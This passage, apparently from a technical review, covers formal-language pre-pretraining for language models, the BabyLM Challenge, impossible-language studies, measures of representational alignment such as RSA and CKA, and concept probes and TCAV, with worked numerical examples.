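In a larger run with a billion parameters, the model that began with brackets needed 33% fewer tokens than the ordinary model to reach the same loss. It used 1.10 billion tokens in total, of which only about 0.03 billion were brackets, while the ordinary model used 1.63 billion.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the model reuses what it learns from brackets. After pre-pretraining, they identified which half of its *attention heads*, the units that carry out attention, mattered most for brackets. When they removed the other half after training on English, the model did better on text and on BLiMP than when they removed a random half. They conclude that the model uses the same heads for syntax. But all four formal languages they tested improved BLiMP scores, including the one that only repeats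 strings and has no hierarchy, so a higher score does not require learning nested structure.

### Whether the head start lasts

The saving of 33% came from a single run, and later results vary widely. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment in six European languages with three random seeds for each setup. Among their smallest models, 20 of the 48 combinations of human language, formal language and *tokenizer* (the program that splits text into tokens) gained in all three runs, 6 lost in all three, and 22 had mixed results. English gained consistently in seven of its eight combinations and Albanian in only one. If models were learning about crossing links from k-Shuffle Dyck, it should help more with languages that have more of these links, but the researchers found no stable relation.

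Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested larger models, combining three sizes of up to 3 billion parameters with four mixtures of training text. In 9 of the 12 combinations, k-Shuffle Dyck raised the average score on ten general benchmarks by at least 0.6 points, and the gain across those nine averaged 1.6 points. One model with 3 billion parameters scored higher after 63 billion tokens than the ordinary model did after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the gain averaged 0.6 points.

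These gains don't seem to come from grammar. BLiMP scores rose in 9 of the 12 combinations, but only one of these gains was larger than the score's fluctuation during training. Scores on a test of recalling a list of nouns from earlier in the text rose in all 12. Training first on *neural cellular automata*, grids of cells that repeatedly change according to a fixed rule, helped about as much as training first on brackets, even though the automata have no nested links. Training on a task that only requires removing repeated tokens lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that useful tasks teach a model to find a particular item earlier in a sequence, as when it matches a closing bracket to an opening one.

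This explanation is plausible, but it relies heavily on one task that failed. BLiMP is also too noisy here to rule out a small grammatical benefit. At one point in the longest runs, the model that began with brackets scored 15.5 points lower than the ordinary model on BLiMP but higher on the general benchmarks.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, question whether the ordinary models in such comparisons were as good as they could be. They reproduced an earlier result in which cellular automata improved *perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss, by 5.4%. They then made the random starting values of the token vectors smaller. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the automata's advantage disappeared.

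They also compared two ways of accounting for the computation used in the synthetic phase. When the phase was added to training on a fixed amount of text, it helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but with the best starting values the benefit was gone by a billion tokens. When total computation was held equal, no model trained first on synthetic data predicted text better than a model trained only on natural text. This was true even when only 100 million tokens were available and the ordinary model trained on them repeatedly, and it was also true of a model with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens.

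One possible reason is forgetting, since the models' ability to predict brackets began to fade as soon as training on text started. Mixing the brackets into the text throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve text prediction. The forgetting doesn't contradict the finding about attention heads, because a head can take on a new function and stop performing the old one.

The two studies disagree about larger models. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared training on brackets with the same number of extra steps on ordinary text, and brackets gave better results in 10 of the 12 combinations. But they reset the optimizer, the part of the training procedure that keeps track of recent changes to the weights, between the two phases. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset harmed a model trained only on text. Nobody has tested at 3 or 7 billion parameters whether the gain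 remains with better starting values and a control without the reset. So far, there is good evidence that this kind of built-in structure helps when text is scarce, but only weak evidence that it is worth adding when text is plentiful.

The BabyLM Challenge is an annual competition to train language models on amounts of text closer to what a child hears. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes two standard tracks, which allow 100 million and 10 million words, and a track for English, Dutch and Chinese added in the 2026 edition. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the rules allow ten training passes over the text and don't limit computation.

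The winning systems have mostly changed how a model learns from text. GPT-BERT won both tracks in 2024, as *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) reports. It combines predicting the next word with predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. In 2025, the best system for language tasks in the smaller track learned only by predicting hidden words, and adjusted which words to hide as training went on. The two best of 18 entries in *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) also read text in both directions. Predicting from both sides is an inductive bias too, but a general one that involves no trees or brackets. These results show that a system can win without explicit grammar, but they cannot show that explicit grammar is useless, because the entries differ in many ways.

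### Learning a good starting point

In pre-pretraining, researchers choose one formal language and hope that training on it leaves the weights in a useful state. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), McCoy and Griffiths instead searched directly for weights from which a network can learn a new language quickly. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2025.

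They began with a *Bayesian prior*, which here gives every possible formal language a probability before the learner sees any examples. A small set of operations, such as "followed by", "or" and "one or more copies of", generates the languages. In one language, each string might be an A, then one or more Cs, then an F or a B, so the language would include ACF and ACCB. Languages that need fewer operations get a higher probability, so the prior favors simple rules.

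The network then goes through thousands of episodes, each with a language drawn from this prior. In the *inner loop*, a copy of the network learns the language from a few training strings in the ordinary way. In the *outer loop*, the procedure tests the copy on other strings from the same language and adjusts the original network's weights so that a future copy would have learned better. With one step of learning in the inner loop, the two updates are

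$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta L_{\text{test}}(\theta')$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights, $\theta'$ for the copy's weights after learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the sizes of the steps.

For example, suppose a network has a single weight, originally 1, and the loss for the current language, in both training and testing, is $(\theta-3)^2$, so the ideal weight is 3. With $\alpha=0.25$, the copy moves from 1 to 2 and has a test loss of 1. A slightly higher starting weight would have brought the copy closer to 3, so the outer loop raises the original weight, to 1.5 if $\beta=0.5$. The procedure then discards the copy and draws another language, whose ideal weight may be different. Over many episodes, the original weight moves to a value from which one step brings the copy much closer to the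 ideal weight for any likely language.

McCoy and Griffiths tested their network on 56 formal languages that did not appear in these episodes. It learned them from about as few examples as a Bayesian model that works with explicit rules, while the same network with ordinary starting weights needed roughly ten times as many. The Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days to learn a language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes. This speed let the researchers train the network on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and it then handled recursion better than a standard network. They used an LSTM, an older type of network, because the method worked less well with transformers.

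The measure of success on formal languages was lenient. It compared the 25 strings that a network considers most probable with the 25 most frequent strings in the language. Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, used longer strings to test the language in which some number of As precedes the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, the network had a perfect score on the original measure, but it predicted the end of a string correctly only up to 38 As. The longest training string had 16 As, so the network had generalized, but it had not learned to count without limit. The Bayesian model had learned the rule and would be right at any length.

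Well and colleagues also object to the claim that the procedure gives the network a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas here the prior affects only the starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each new language for 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for about 50 passes, the network increasingly fitted the training strings at the expense of other strings. A good starting point combined with little training can act like a prior, but the result then depends on when training stops.

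Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, found that such networks acquire mechanisms useful in many languages, such as counters, rather than a preference for simple rules. Training on a single well-chosen formal language could help as much as training on 5,000. As with brackets, researchers who generate data from a target structure can end up building in a general skill that the data happen to train.

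### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

If networks lack human inductive biases, they should be able to learn languages that people cannot. The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that an innate universal grammar limits which languages people can learn, while language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. He concludes that we can learn nothing from these models about how people learn language.

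*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim by altering English text in ways that no human language seems to allow, such as by reversing or shuffling words. GPT-2, a language model, was trained from scratch on each version and learned ordinary English better than the altered versions. The linguists Futrell and Mahowald have since argued that infants and language models both find real human languages easier to learn than unnatural ones. On this view, a learner with no built-in grammar shares some human preferences, so those preferences alone are not evidence of an innate grammar.

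*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) replies that GPT-2 learned several of the altered languages almost as easily as English, and that the hardest one consisted of randomly shuffled words. Random shuffling would make prediction harder for any learner. Ten different words can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so shuffling them can add up to about 22 bits of information that no rule could predict. The comparison is fairer when the alteration can be undone. Reversing a text, for example, neither adds nor removes information, so an ideal predictor would do equally well on both versions, and any difference must come from the learner.

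Studies conflict on whether language models distinguish natural English from reversed English. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small GPT-2 ended with a loss of 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text, but with only one run of each. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) cites a study in which models did not distinguish the two.

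In a 2025 reply in *Computational Linguistics*, Hunter points out that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases. This is the contrast that matters most for claims about innate grammar. A rule such as "the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject" depends on phrases, while "the verb agrees with the fourth word before it" depends on counting. A model's preference for English over shuffled English doesn't show which kind of rule it would favour.

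Other researchers extended the experiment beyond English. In *Anything Goes?* (2025), GPT-2 usually learned a language better than impossible versions of it, though the difference was weaker for some versions with local shuffling. But it did not learn all the real languages better than all the impossible ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) found that each language was about as easy to learn as its own impossible versions, and that models often learned the impossible ones better. A model with a general bias toward human languages should learn real languages better than impossible ones, whichever language the researchers start from.

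The critics infer that people have inductive biases that language models lack, and some conclude that studying the models reveals nothing about how children acquire language. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. A model that easily learns an impossible language is a poor model of human limits, but it may still show how much of a real language a learner can acquire from text alone. The evidence about people is also indirect, because no one can raise a child on reversed English to see whether the child would learn it. *Large language models are not about natural language* cites brain studies in which impossible languages, unlike possible ones, inhibited a network that includes Broca's area, a region involved in language.

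## Comparing human and machine representations with similarity scores

A similarity score summarises all the relations among a set of items in a single number, whereas an odd-one-out question or a minimal pair tests one choice at a time. The score measures *representational alignment*, the degree to which two systems place the same items in similar relations to one another. The two systems' vectors can rarely be compared entry by entry. For example, the SPoSE vectors that describe people's judgments of the THINGS objects have 66 entries, while AligNet's teacher turns each image into a vector with 1,152. No entry in one corresponds to a particular entry in the other, so we can't subtract the human vector for "dog" from the network's.

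One way to compare two systems' representations is to compare the items within each system first. If both systems have a vector for each of $n$ items, each also has a distance for every pair of items, and the two tables of distances are the same size even if the vectors have different lengths. Another way is to fit a mapping from one system's vectors to the other's. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work in machine learning, cognitive science and neuroscience, breaks any such comparison into five choices: the items, the two systems, what researchers measure in each system, how they turn the measurements into vectors, and the function that compares the vectors. Each choice can change the score. For example, a network that processes an image in a single pass may resemble people who have to answer quickly but not people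 who have plenty of time.

### Four measures

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, begins by computing the dissimilarity of every pair of items within each system. This is often the straight-line distance between the two vectors, or 1 minus their correlation. Researchers then list the dissimilarities in the same order for both systems and correlate the lists. They often use Spearman's correlation, which replaces each value with its rank. If there are $m$ pairs without ties, and $d$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, then

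$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

The result runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Four items form six pairs. In this invented example, rank 1 is the most similar pair:

| Pair | Human rank | Model rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–lizard | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| dog–leaf | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| dog–car | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| lizard–leaf | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| lizard–car | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
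| leaf–car | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so $\rho = 1 - 108/210$, or about 0.49. Dog–lizard lowers the correlation the most, accounting for half of the total. People find these two animals the most similar pair, but the model ranks them fourth. If dog–lizard moved to first place in the model and the other five pairs kept their order, the sum would fall to 4 and the correlation would rise to 0.89. Moving dog–car to its human rank instead would raise it only to 0.77. With only six pairs, 128 of the 720 possible orders would score at least as high as this model, so a random order would do so about 18% of the time.

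An RSA score based on straight-line distances stays the same if all of a system's vectors are shifted by the same amount, rotated or reflected together, or multiplied by the same positive number. Comparing only the ranks of the distances also discards how much larger one distance is than another. If the dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation, adding a constant to every entry of one item's vector doesn't change the score, but rotating the vectors can.

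*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses dot products instead of distances. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two systems' vectors, with one row for each item, after subtracting each column's average. Then $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$ are two $n$-by-$n$ tables of dot products between items, and the usual linear version of CKA is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert L\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

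Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale.

Two papers that both report "CKA" may have used different estimators, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn in their survey that this choice can greatly change the score. The formula above is biased, partly because it includes each item's dot product with itself. These products are always positive, so they raise the score even when the two systems have nothing in common. If the vectors have far more entries than there are items, two sets of random vectors can score close to 1. Other estimators leave these products out and correct for the rest of the bias.

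*Procrustes distance* measures how far apart the two sets of points remain after one has rotated or reflected one set to fit the other as closely as possible. It requires vectors of equal length, so researchers add zeros to the shorter ones or reduce the longer ones. After centring both sets and scaling each so that its squared entries add up to 1, the distance is

$$d(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F$$

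where $Q$ is the rotation or reflection. A distance of 0 means that the two sets have the same shape, and the largest possible distance is $\sqrt2$. Like CKA, this measure ignores shifts, rotations, reflections and overall scale.

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, report the same fit as a share of variance. They asked each of 77 language models 35,000 times which of two objects was more like a third, using 128 of the THINGS objects. They fitted vectors with 30 entries to each model's answers and computed

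$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error left after the best fit}}{\text{sum of squares of the human vectors}}$$

Using the models' answers in this way avoids having to decide which layer of a language model to compare with people.

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* considers only the items closest to each item. If $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in system $X$, the score is

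$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

The overlap score runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on which items are each item's nearest neighbours. In the example with the dog and the lizard, people's nearest neighbours are lizard for the dog, dog for the lizard, car for the leaf and leaf for the car. The model's are car for the dog, leaf for the lizard, lizard for the leaf and leaf for the car. Only the car has the same neighbour in both, so the overlap for $k=1$ is 0.25. Choosing neighbours at random would give 0.33 on average. A model with a positive rank correlation can therefore do worse than chance at matching people's nearest neighbours.

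The measures respond differently to the same change, as the earlier vectors for the robin (4, 3), the penguin (1, 3) and the bat (4, 1) show. Doubling the second entry of each vector made the penguin, instead of the bat, the robin's nearest neighbour. The last column compares the original vectors with the changed ones.

| Measure | Range | Changes that leave the score the same | Score after the doubling |
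|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (straight-line distance, Spearman) | −1 to 1 | Shift, rotation, reflection, overall scale, and any other change that keeps the order of the distances | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0 to 1 | Shift, rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.88 |
| Procrustes $R^2$ | 0 to 1 | Shift, rotation, reflection, overall scale | 0.92 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap ($k=1$) | 0 to 1 | Shift, rotation, reflection, overall scale, and any other change that keeps the neighbours | 0.67 |

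Studdiford and colleagues describe CKA as invariant to linear transformations, but this is too broad. Doubling the same entry in every vector is a linear transformation, and it lowers CKA to 0.88. A fitted linear map could halve that entry again, leaving no difference.

### How the choice of items changes a score

Suppose researchers compare a network with people on ten animals and ten vehicles. Both treat any two animals or any two vehicles as more similar than an animal and a vehicle. Otherwise, the network's ranking of pairs by similarity is unrelated to people's. Of the 190 pairs, 100 combine an animal with a vehicle, and agreeing on which pairs those are is enough to produce an expected Spearman correlation of about 0.75. On the ten animals alone, the expected correlation is zero. A score of 0.75 on such items could come from a network with a rich human-like structure or from one that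 only tells animals from vehicles.

Natural photographs cause a similar problem, because properties that people and networks might use separately, such as shape and texture, tend to occur together. An elephant's outline normally comes with an elephant's skin, so two systems can agree about photographs of elephants even if one relies on the outline and the other on the skin. Changing the dataset can also change what a network's units seem to respond to. According to the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues, researchers found units in the language model BERT that appeared to encode song titles in one dataset and dates of historical events in another.

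Very simple artificial items have the opposite weakness, since systems may process them differently from everyday ones. The survey therefore recommends combining varied natural items with controlled ones that separate the confounded properties, and testing on new kinds of item. Researchers can also search for the items on which the candidate models disagree most and show those to people. These items help researchers choose between models, but they are unrepresentative by design, so they don't show how well any model does in general.

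### When measures disagree

The survey describes two systems for which regression and RSA give opposite results. The first system represents signal A in 99% of its units and signal B in the other 1%, and the second has the proportions reversed. Regression, which fits a linear map from one system to the other, gives a perfect score because both systems contain both signals. RSA would classify them as very dissimilar.

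The result depends on which measure is used and how it is computed. Suppose each system has 100 units, each signal is either on or off, and there are four items, one for each combination. Linear CKA is then only 0.02. RSA gives −0.48 if researchers correlate the squared distances directly, but 0.50 if they correlate the ranks, because both systems place the items that differ in both signals farthest apart. All three values are correct. Regression is suited to testing whether the second system contains the same information, but not whether the two systems treat the same items as similar.

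Different similarity measures can agree. When Studdiford and colleagues compared 77 language models with people, CKA and RSA scores were highly correlated with Procrustes scores. But this result comes from one set of models and items, so the survey's advice to compute several measures and see which conclusions hold across them is still sensible.

### Simple features can dominate

Most of these measures give large differences between vectors more weight than small ones. That is reasonable only if a network represents its most important features with large differences. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this assumption on small networks trained to compute two features at once from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of a single entry, and the hard feature was whether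 the sum of four other entries was odd. After training, the networks computed both features perfectly on new inputs.

The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the network's vectors each feature explained. Let $h(x)$ be the vector in the last layer before the output, with the average vector subtracted, and let $w f(x)$ be the best linear prediction of it from the feature's value $f(x)$. The share of variance is

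$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h(x)-wf(x)\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h(x)\rVert^2}$$

The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. Changing the easy feature therefore changes the squared distance between two inputs about ten times as much as changing the hard one. The network still relied on the small differences. When the researchers moved the vectors along the hard feature's direction, the network's answers about that feature flipped, while its answers about the easy one stayed the same unless the change was extremely large.

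The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking that at least one is on and that not both are, or by checking each of the two acceptable combinations separately. These methods leave different patterns in the vectors. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and counted every pattern over its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

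Features present in only 10% of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of it. The bias towards easy features appeared in several types of network, but some image networks with shortcut connections between layers (ResNets) represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) used RSA to compare networks trained on an easy feature, a hard feature, or both. A network trained on both looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one, although it did both tasks equally well. When they trained networks on several features at once, networks with the same hard tasks could look less similar to one another than to networks with easier tasks based on the same inputs. A high score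 may therefore mean only that two systems share the simple features, and a low score doesn't rule out that they compute the same thing. The researchers suggest this might help explain why very different network designs match brain recordings about equally well.

These were small networks with artificial tasks, and nobody knows how far human representations have the same bias. But it matters for concepts, because if colour or background explains most of the variance in a network's vectors, a comparison may reveal little about how the network represents what makes something a bird.

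### When a fitted transform hides the differences

If a network contains the right information but gives it too little weight, researchers can fit new weights before comparing it with people. Peterson and colleagues improved the match with people by fitting one weight per feature, and AligNet's researchers did so with a full linear transform. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, asked whether the model that matches best after such a fit is the one most like the system that produced the data.

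With human data, nobody knows which model is correct, so Avitan and Golan generated artificial data from known models, a method called *model recovery*. For each of 20 image networks with different designs and training objectives, they fitted a linear transform $W$ to 4.5 million human judgments from THINGS. As with AligNet's teacher, the transformed vectors then gave a probability for each possible odd one out. Avitan and Golan adjusted the temperature in the choice rule until the answers varied as much as people's did on 1,000 triplets, each judged by about 30 people, with a noise ceiling of 67.8%. Each network then served as a simulated participant with a known representation and a realistic amount of noise.

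They then used one network at a time to generate one answer for each new random triplet, and used all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, to predict them. Each network started again from its original vectors and learned a new $W$ from the artificial answers, as in an experiment with people. The researchers scored the predictions on images not used for fitting. Recovery succeeded if the network that had generated the answers predicted them best. For each of 18 dataset sizes, they ran 600 simulations, 30 for each network.

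With thousands of training triplets, the right network was picked in fewer than 20% of the simulations, compared with 5% expected from guessing. The success rate was below 50% with 100,000 triplets and stayed below 80% with 4.2 million. When Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, the success rate levelled off near 70%.

The winning network often differed from the right one in important ways, which makes these errors more serious than mix-ups between nearly identical networks. In the larger set, at the largest dataset size, the two networks had the same type of training objective (labels, images alone, or images with text) in only 73.7% of cases and the same type of architecture in only 70.3%.

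A network can lose on its own answers because it no longer has the transform that produced them and has to learn a new one from noisy data. Another network may start closer to the human-like arrangement and need less correction. One version of CLIP often won on other networks' answers, and its transform had changed the distances between images very little, while the networks that often lost on their own answers had needed large changes. The network that produced the answers also tended to have a smaller lead over a rival when its transformed vectors varied along many dimensions. Reducing every network to 500 dimensions did not improve recovery, so the number of fitted parameters was not the cause.

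Avitan and Golan also varied the flexibility of the fit. The table gives the number of fitted values for a network with 1,024 units. It also gives the accuracy of the 20 networks on the real human judgments, calculated from their individual scores.

| Transform | Fitted values | Average accuracy | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9–53.7% |
| One weight per unit | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9–55.8% |
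| 30 combinations of units | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2–59.4% |
| Full linear transform | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7–59.6% |

As the transforms became more flexible, the networks predicted the human data better but became harder to tell apart. Before fitting, the distances between images in two different networks typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5. The full transforms made these distances much more alike, and several of the best networks were then statistically tied on the human data. The last step in the table seems especially hard to justify, since it multiplies the number of fitted values by 34 without raising average accuracy.

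The philosophers Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that needing a transform to match two systems does not weaken the claim that they share the same relations. If someone trains the same program twice from different random starting points, the vector for "cat" will point in different directions, but a simple transform connects the two sets of vectors. Their argument is convincing for rotations, which preserve every distance. But a general linear transform can change which items are neighbours, as doubling one entry did for the robin. If two systems match only after such a change, the match shows only that one contains the information needed to reproduce the other's relations, not that it already had those relations.

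A transform alone brought the smaller SigLIP network almost as close to people's judgments as AligNet did, but this does not show that the network had already organised images as people do.

Avitan and Golan tested only one task and one set of networks, so their percentages will not apply to other comparisons, and results may differ for brain recordings. Their test was also easier in one respect than comparing networks with people, because the right answer was always among the candidates, whereas no candidate network is a human mind. A method that passes a recovery test could still pick a poor model of people, but there is little reason to trust the choice of a method that fails.

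### What to report with a score

Researchers who publish a similarity score should state which items they used, how they chose them, and the exact measure, including the type of dissimilarity for RSA or the estimator for CKA. If they fitted a transform before comparing the representations, they should also report how many parameters they fitted, on which data, and whether they tested the result on other items. The score without fitting is also worth reporting, since the difference between the two scores shows how much the transform contributed.

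Readers also need the noise ceiling to interpret a similarity score, although a model that reaches it may still be missing something. Brain researchers often estimate the ceiling from how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. Lampinen and colleagues point out that two people could compute the same thing with different patterns of activity, so this method may treat an ability they share as noise.

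A baseline shows how high a score can be without any of the structure in question. Researchers can get one by shuffling which vector belongs to which item and recomputing the score, or by testing an untrained network. In the 2024 experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, a simple classifier could decode the easy feature from an untrained network's vectors with at least 98% accuracy, so finding that feature in a trained network is almost no evidence of what the network learned.

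## Testing whether a model has and uses a concept

A network can match people's similarity judgments overall and still lack a particular concept. If it arranges hundreds of objects as people do but puts penguins among the fish, its score hardly drops. Researchers interested in one concept therefore need a test for it. The easiest tests show whether the network's vectors contain information about the concept, and the harder ones show whether the network uses that information.

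### Probes

The classifier that could read the easy feature from an untrained network was a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's representations. To build one for BIRD, they run labelled photographs through the network, record the vectors at one layer, and train the probe on some of these vectors while leaving the network's own weights alone. They then test the probe on the remaining vectors. A linear probe computes

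$$P(\text{bird}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

A good score can mean little, as the earlier vectors for the robin (4, 3), the penguin (1, 3) and the bat (4, 1) show. With $w=(0,1)$ and $b=-2$, the sum inside $\sigma$ is 1 for both birds and −1 for the bat, so the probe gets all three right. With $w=(1,0)$ and $b=-2.5$, it would do just as well on a made-up category that contains the robin and the bat but not the penguin. A straight line can divide three points into any two groups unless the points lie on a line.

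Testing on new inputs guards against this only if memorized answers don't help with those inputs. In text they often do help, because the same words recur. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore paired each probe with a *control task*. Their real task was to predict a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word got a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so "cabinet" might always count as a verb. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

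| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was the most accurate by a tenth of a point, but it could memorize random tags almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing probes by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to tell which word a vector represents.

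That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that reads properties through a prompt, and it scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's standard, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The researchers questioned whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A representation that clearly identifies each word makes the tags easier to memorize, so low selectivity can be partly due to the network.

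A control probe also has to be able to use the same shortcut as the real probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would work when the researchers copied them into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by reading only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls.

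Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. A probe may well have been able to read "pointed ears" from the vectors of the wolf classifier that relied on snow, even if the classifier's answers didn't depend on ears. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the network may store it in a form that a simple classifier cannot read.

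### Concept activation vectors

*Testing with concept activation vectors* (TCAV), described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), checks whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept. Researchers collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of feathers, and a set of random photographs. They train a linear classifier to separate the two sets using the network's activations at one layer. The *concept activation vector* $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept's side.

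Let $s(h)$ be the score that the rest of the network gives to "bird" when the layer's vector is $h$. The directional derivative $D$ is the rate at which this score rises as the vector moves along $v$, and the TCAV score is the share of bird photographs for which it is positive:

$$D(x)=\nabla s(h_x)\cdot v,\qquad \text{TCAV}=\frac{\text{number of bird photographs with }D(x)>0}{\text{number of bird photographs}}$$

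Suppose that $s(h)=h_1h_2-h_2^2$ and that the direction for "feathers" is $v=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The gradient is then $(h_2,\;h_1-2h_2)$, and four invented photographs give these values:

| Photograph | Vector | Bird score | Gradient | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | (4, 3) | 3 | (3, −2) | 0.2 |
| Penguin | (1, 3) | −6 | (3, −5) | −2.2 |
| Swallow | (5, 2) | 6 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Eagle | (5, 1) | 4 | (1, 3) | 3.0 |

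Three of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The robin counts as much as the eagle, although its derivative is one-fifteenth as large. For this reason, *CEBaB* (2022) uses the derivative itself when it compares such estimates with the measured effects of concepts on a language model's output.

A score of 0.75 means little on its own, because a classifier will find some direction between any two sets of photographs, even two random ones. If $s$ happens to be linear, the gradient is the same for every photograph, and each direction scores either 0 or 1. A meaningless direction then gets a perfect score about half the time. The 2017 paper therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and tests whether the average score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the concept's scores with those of directions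 that separate one random set from another, using Welch's *t*-test:

$$t=\frac{m_c-m_r}{\sqrt{s_c^2/n_c+s_r^2/n_r}}$$

Here $m$, $s$ and $n$ are the average, standard deviation and number of scores for the concept ($c$) and the random directions ($r$). Suppose 20 concept directions average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and 20 random directions average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Then $t$ is about 4.2, above the value of about 2.8 needed for a *p*-value below 0.01. If the concept's average were 0.60, $t$ would be only 1.7. With 500 directions of each kind, however, a concept average of 0.54 would be enough, so a concept can pass the test with a tiny effect.

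The test also cannot detect whether $v$ points in the wrong direction. Suppose one unit, $h_1$, responds to feathers plus the brightness of the photograph, and another, $h_2$, responds to brightness alone. The best way to detect feathers is to subtract $h_2$ from $h_1$, so $v$ points along (1, −1). If a class score depends only on darkness, $s=-h_2$, its gradient is (0, −1), so the derivative along $v$ is positive for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1. But adding feathers to a photograph changes only $h_1$, so the class score stays the same. Repeating the training would not expose the error, because each new classifier would also learn to subtract brightness.

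*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found such errors in experiments that included artificial pictures of birds, and concluded that the usual classifier-based vectors can produce arbitrary TCAV scores. Vectors based on how the activations change when the concept is present did better. In the example, such a vector would point along (1, 0) and the derivative would be zero.

### Adding or removing a direction

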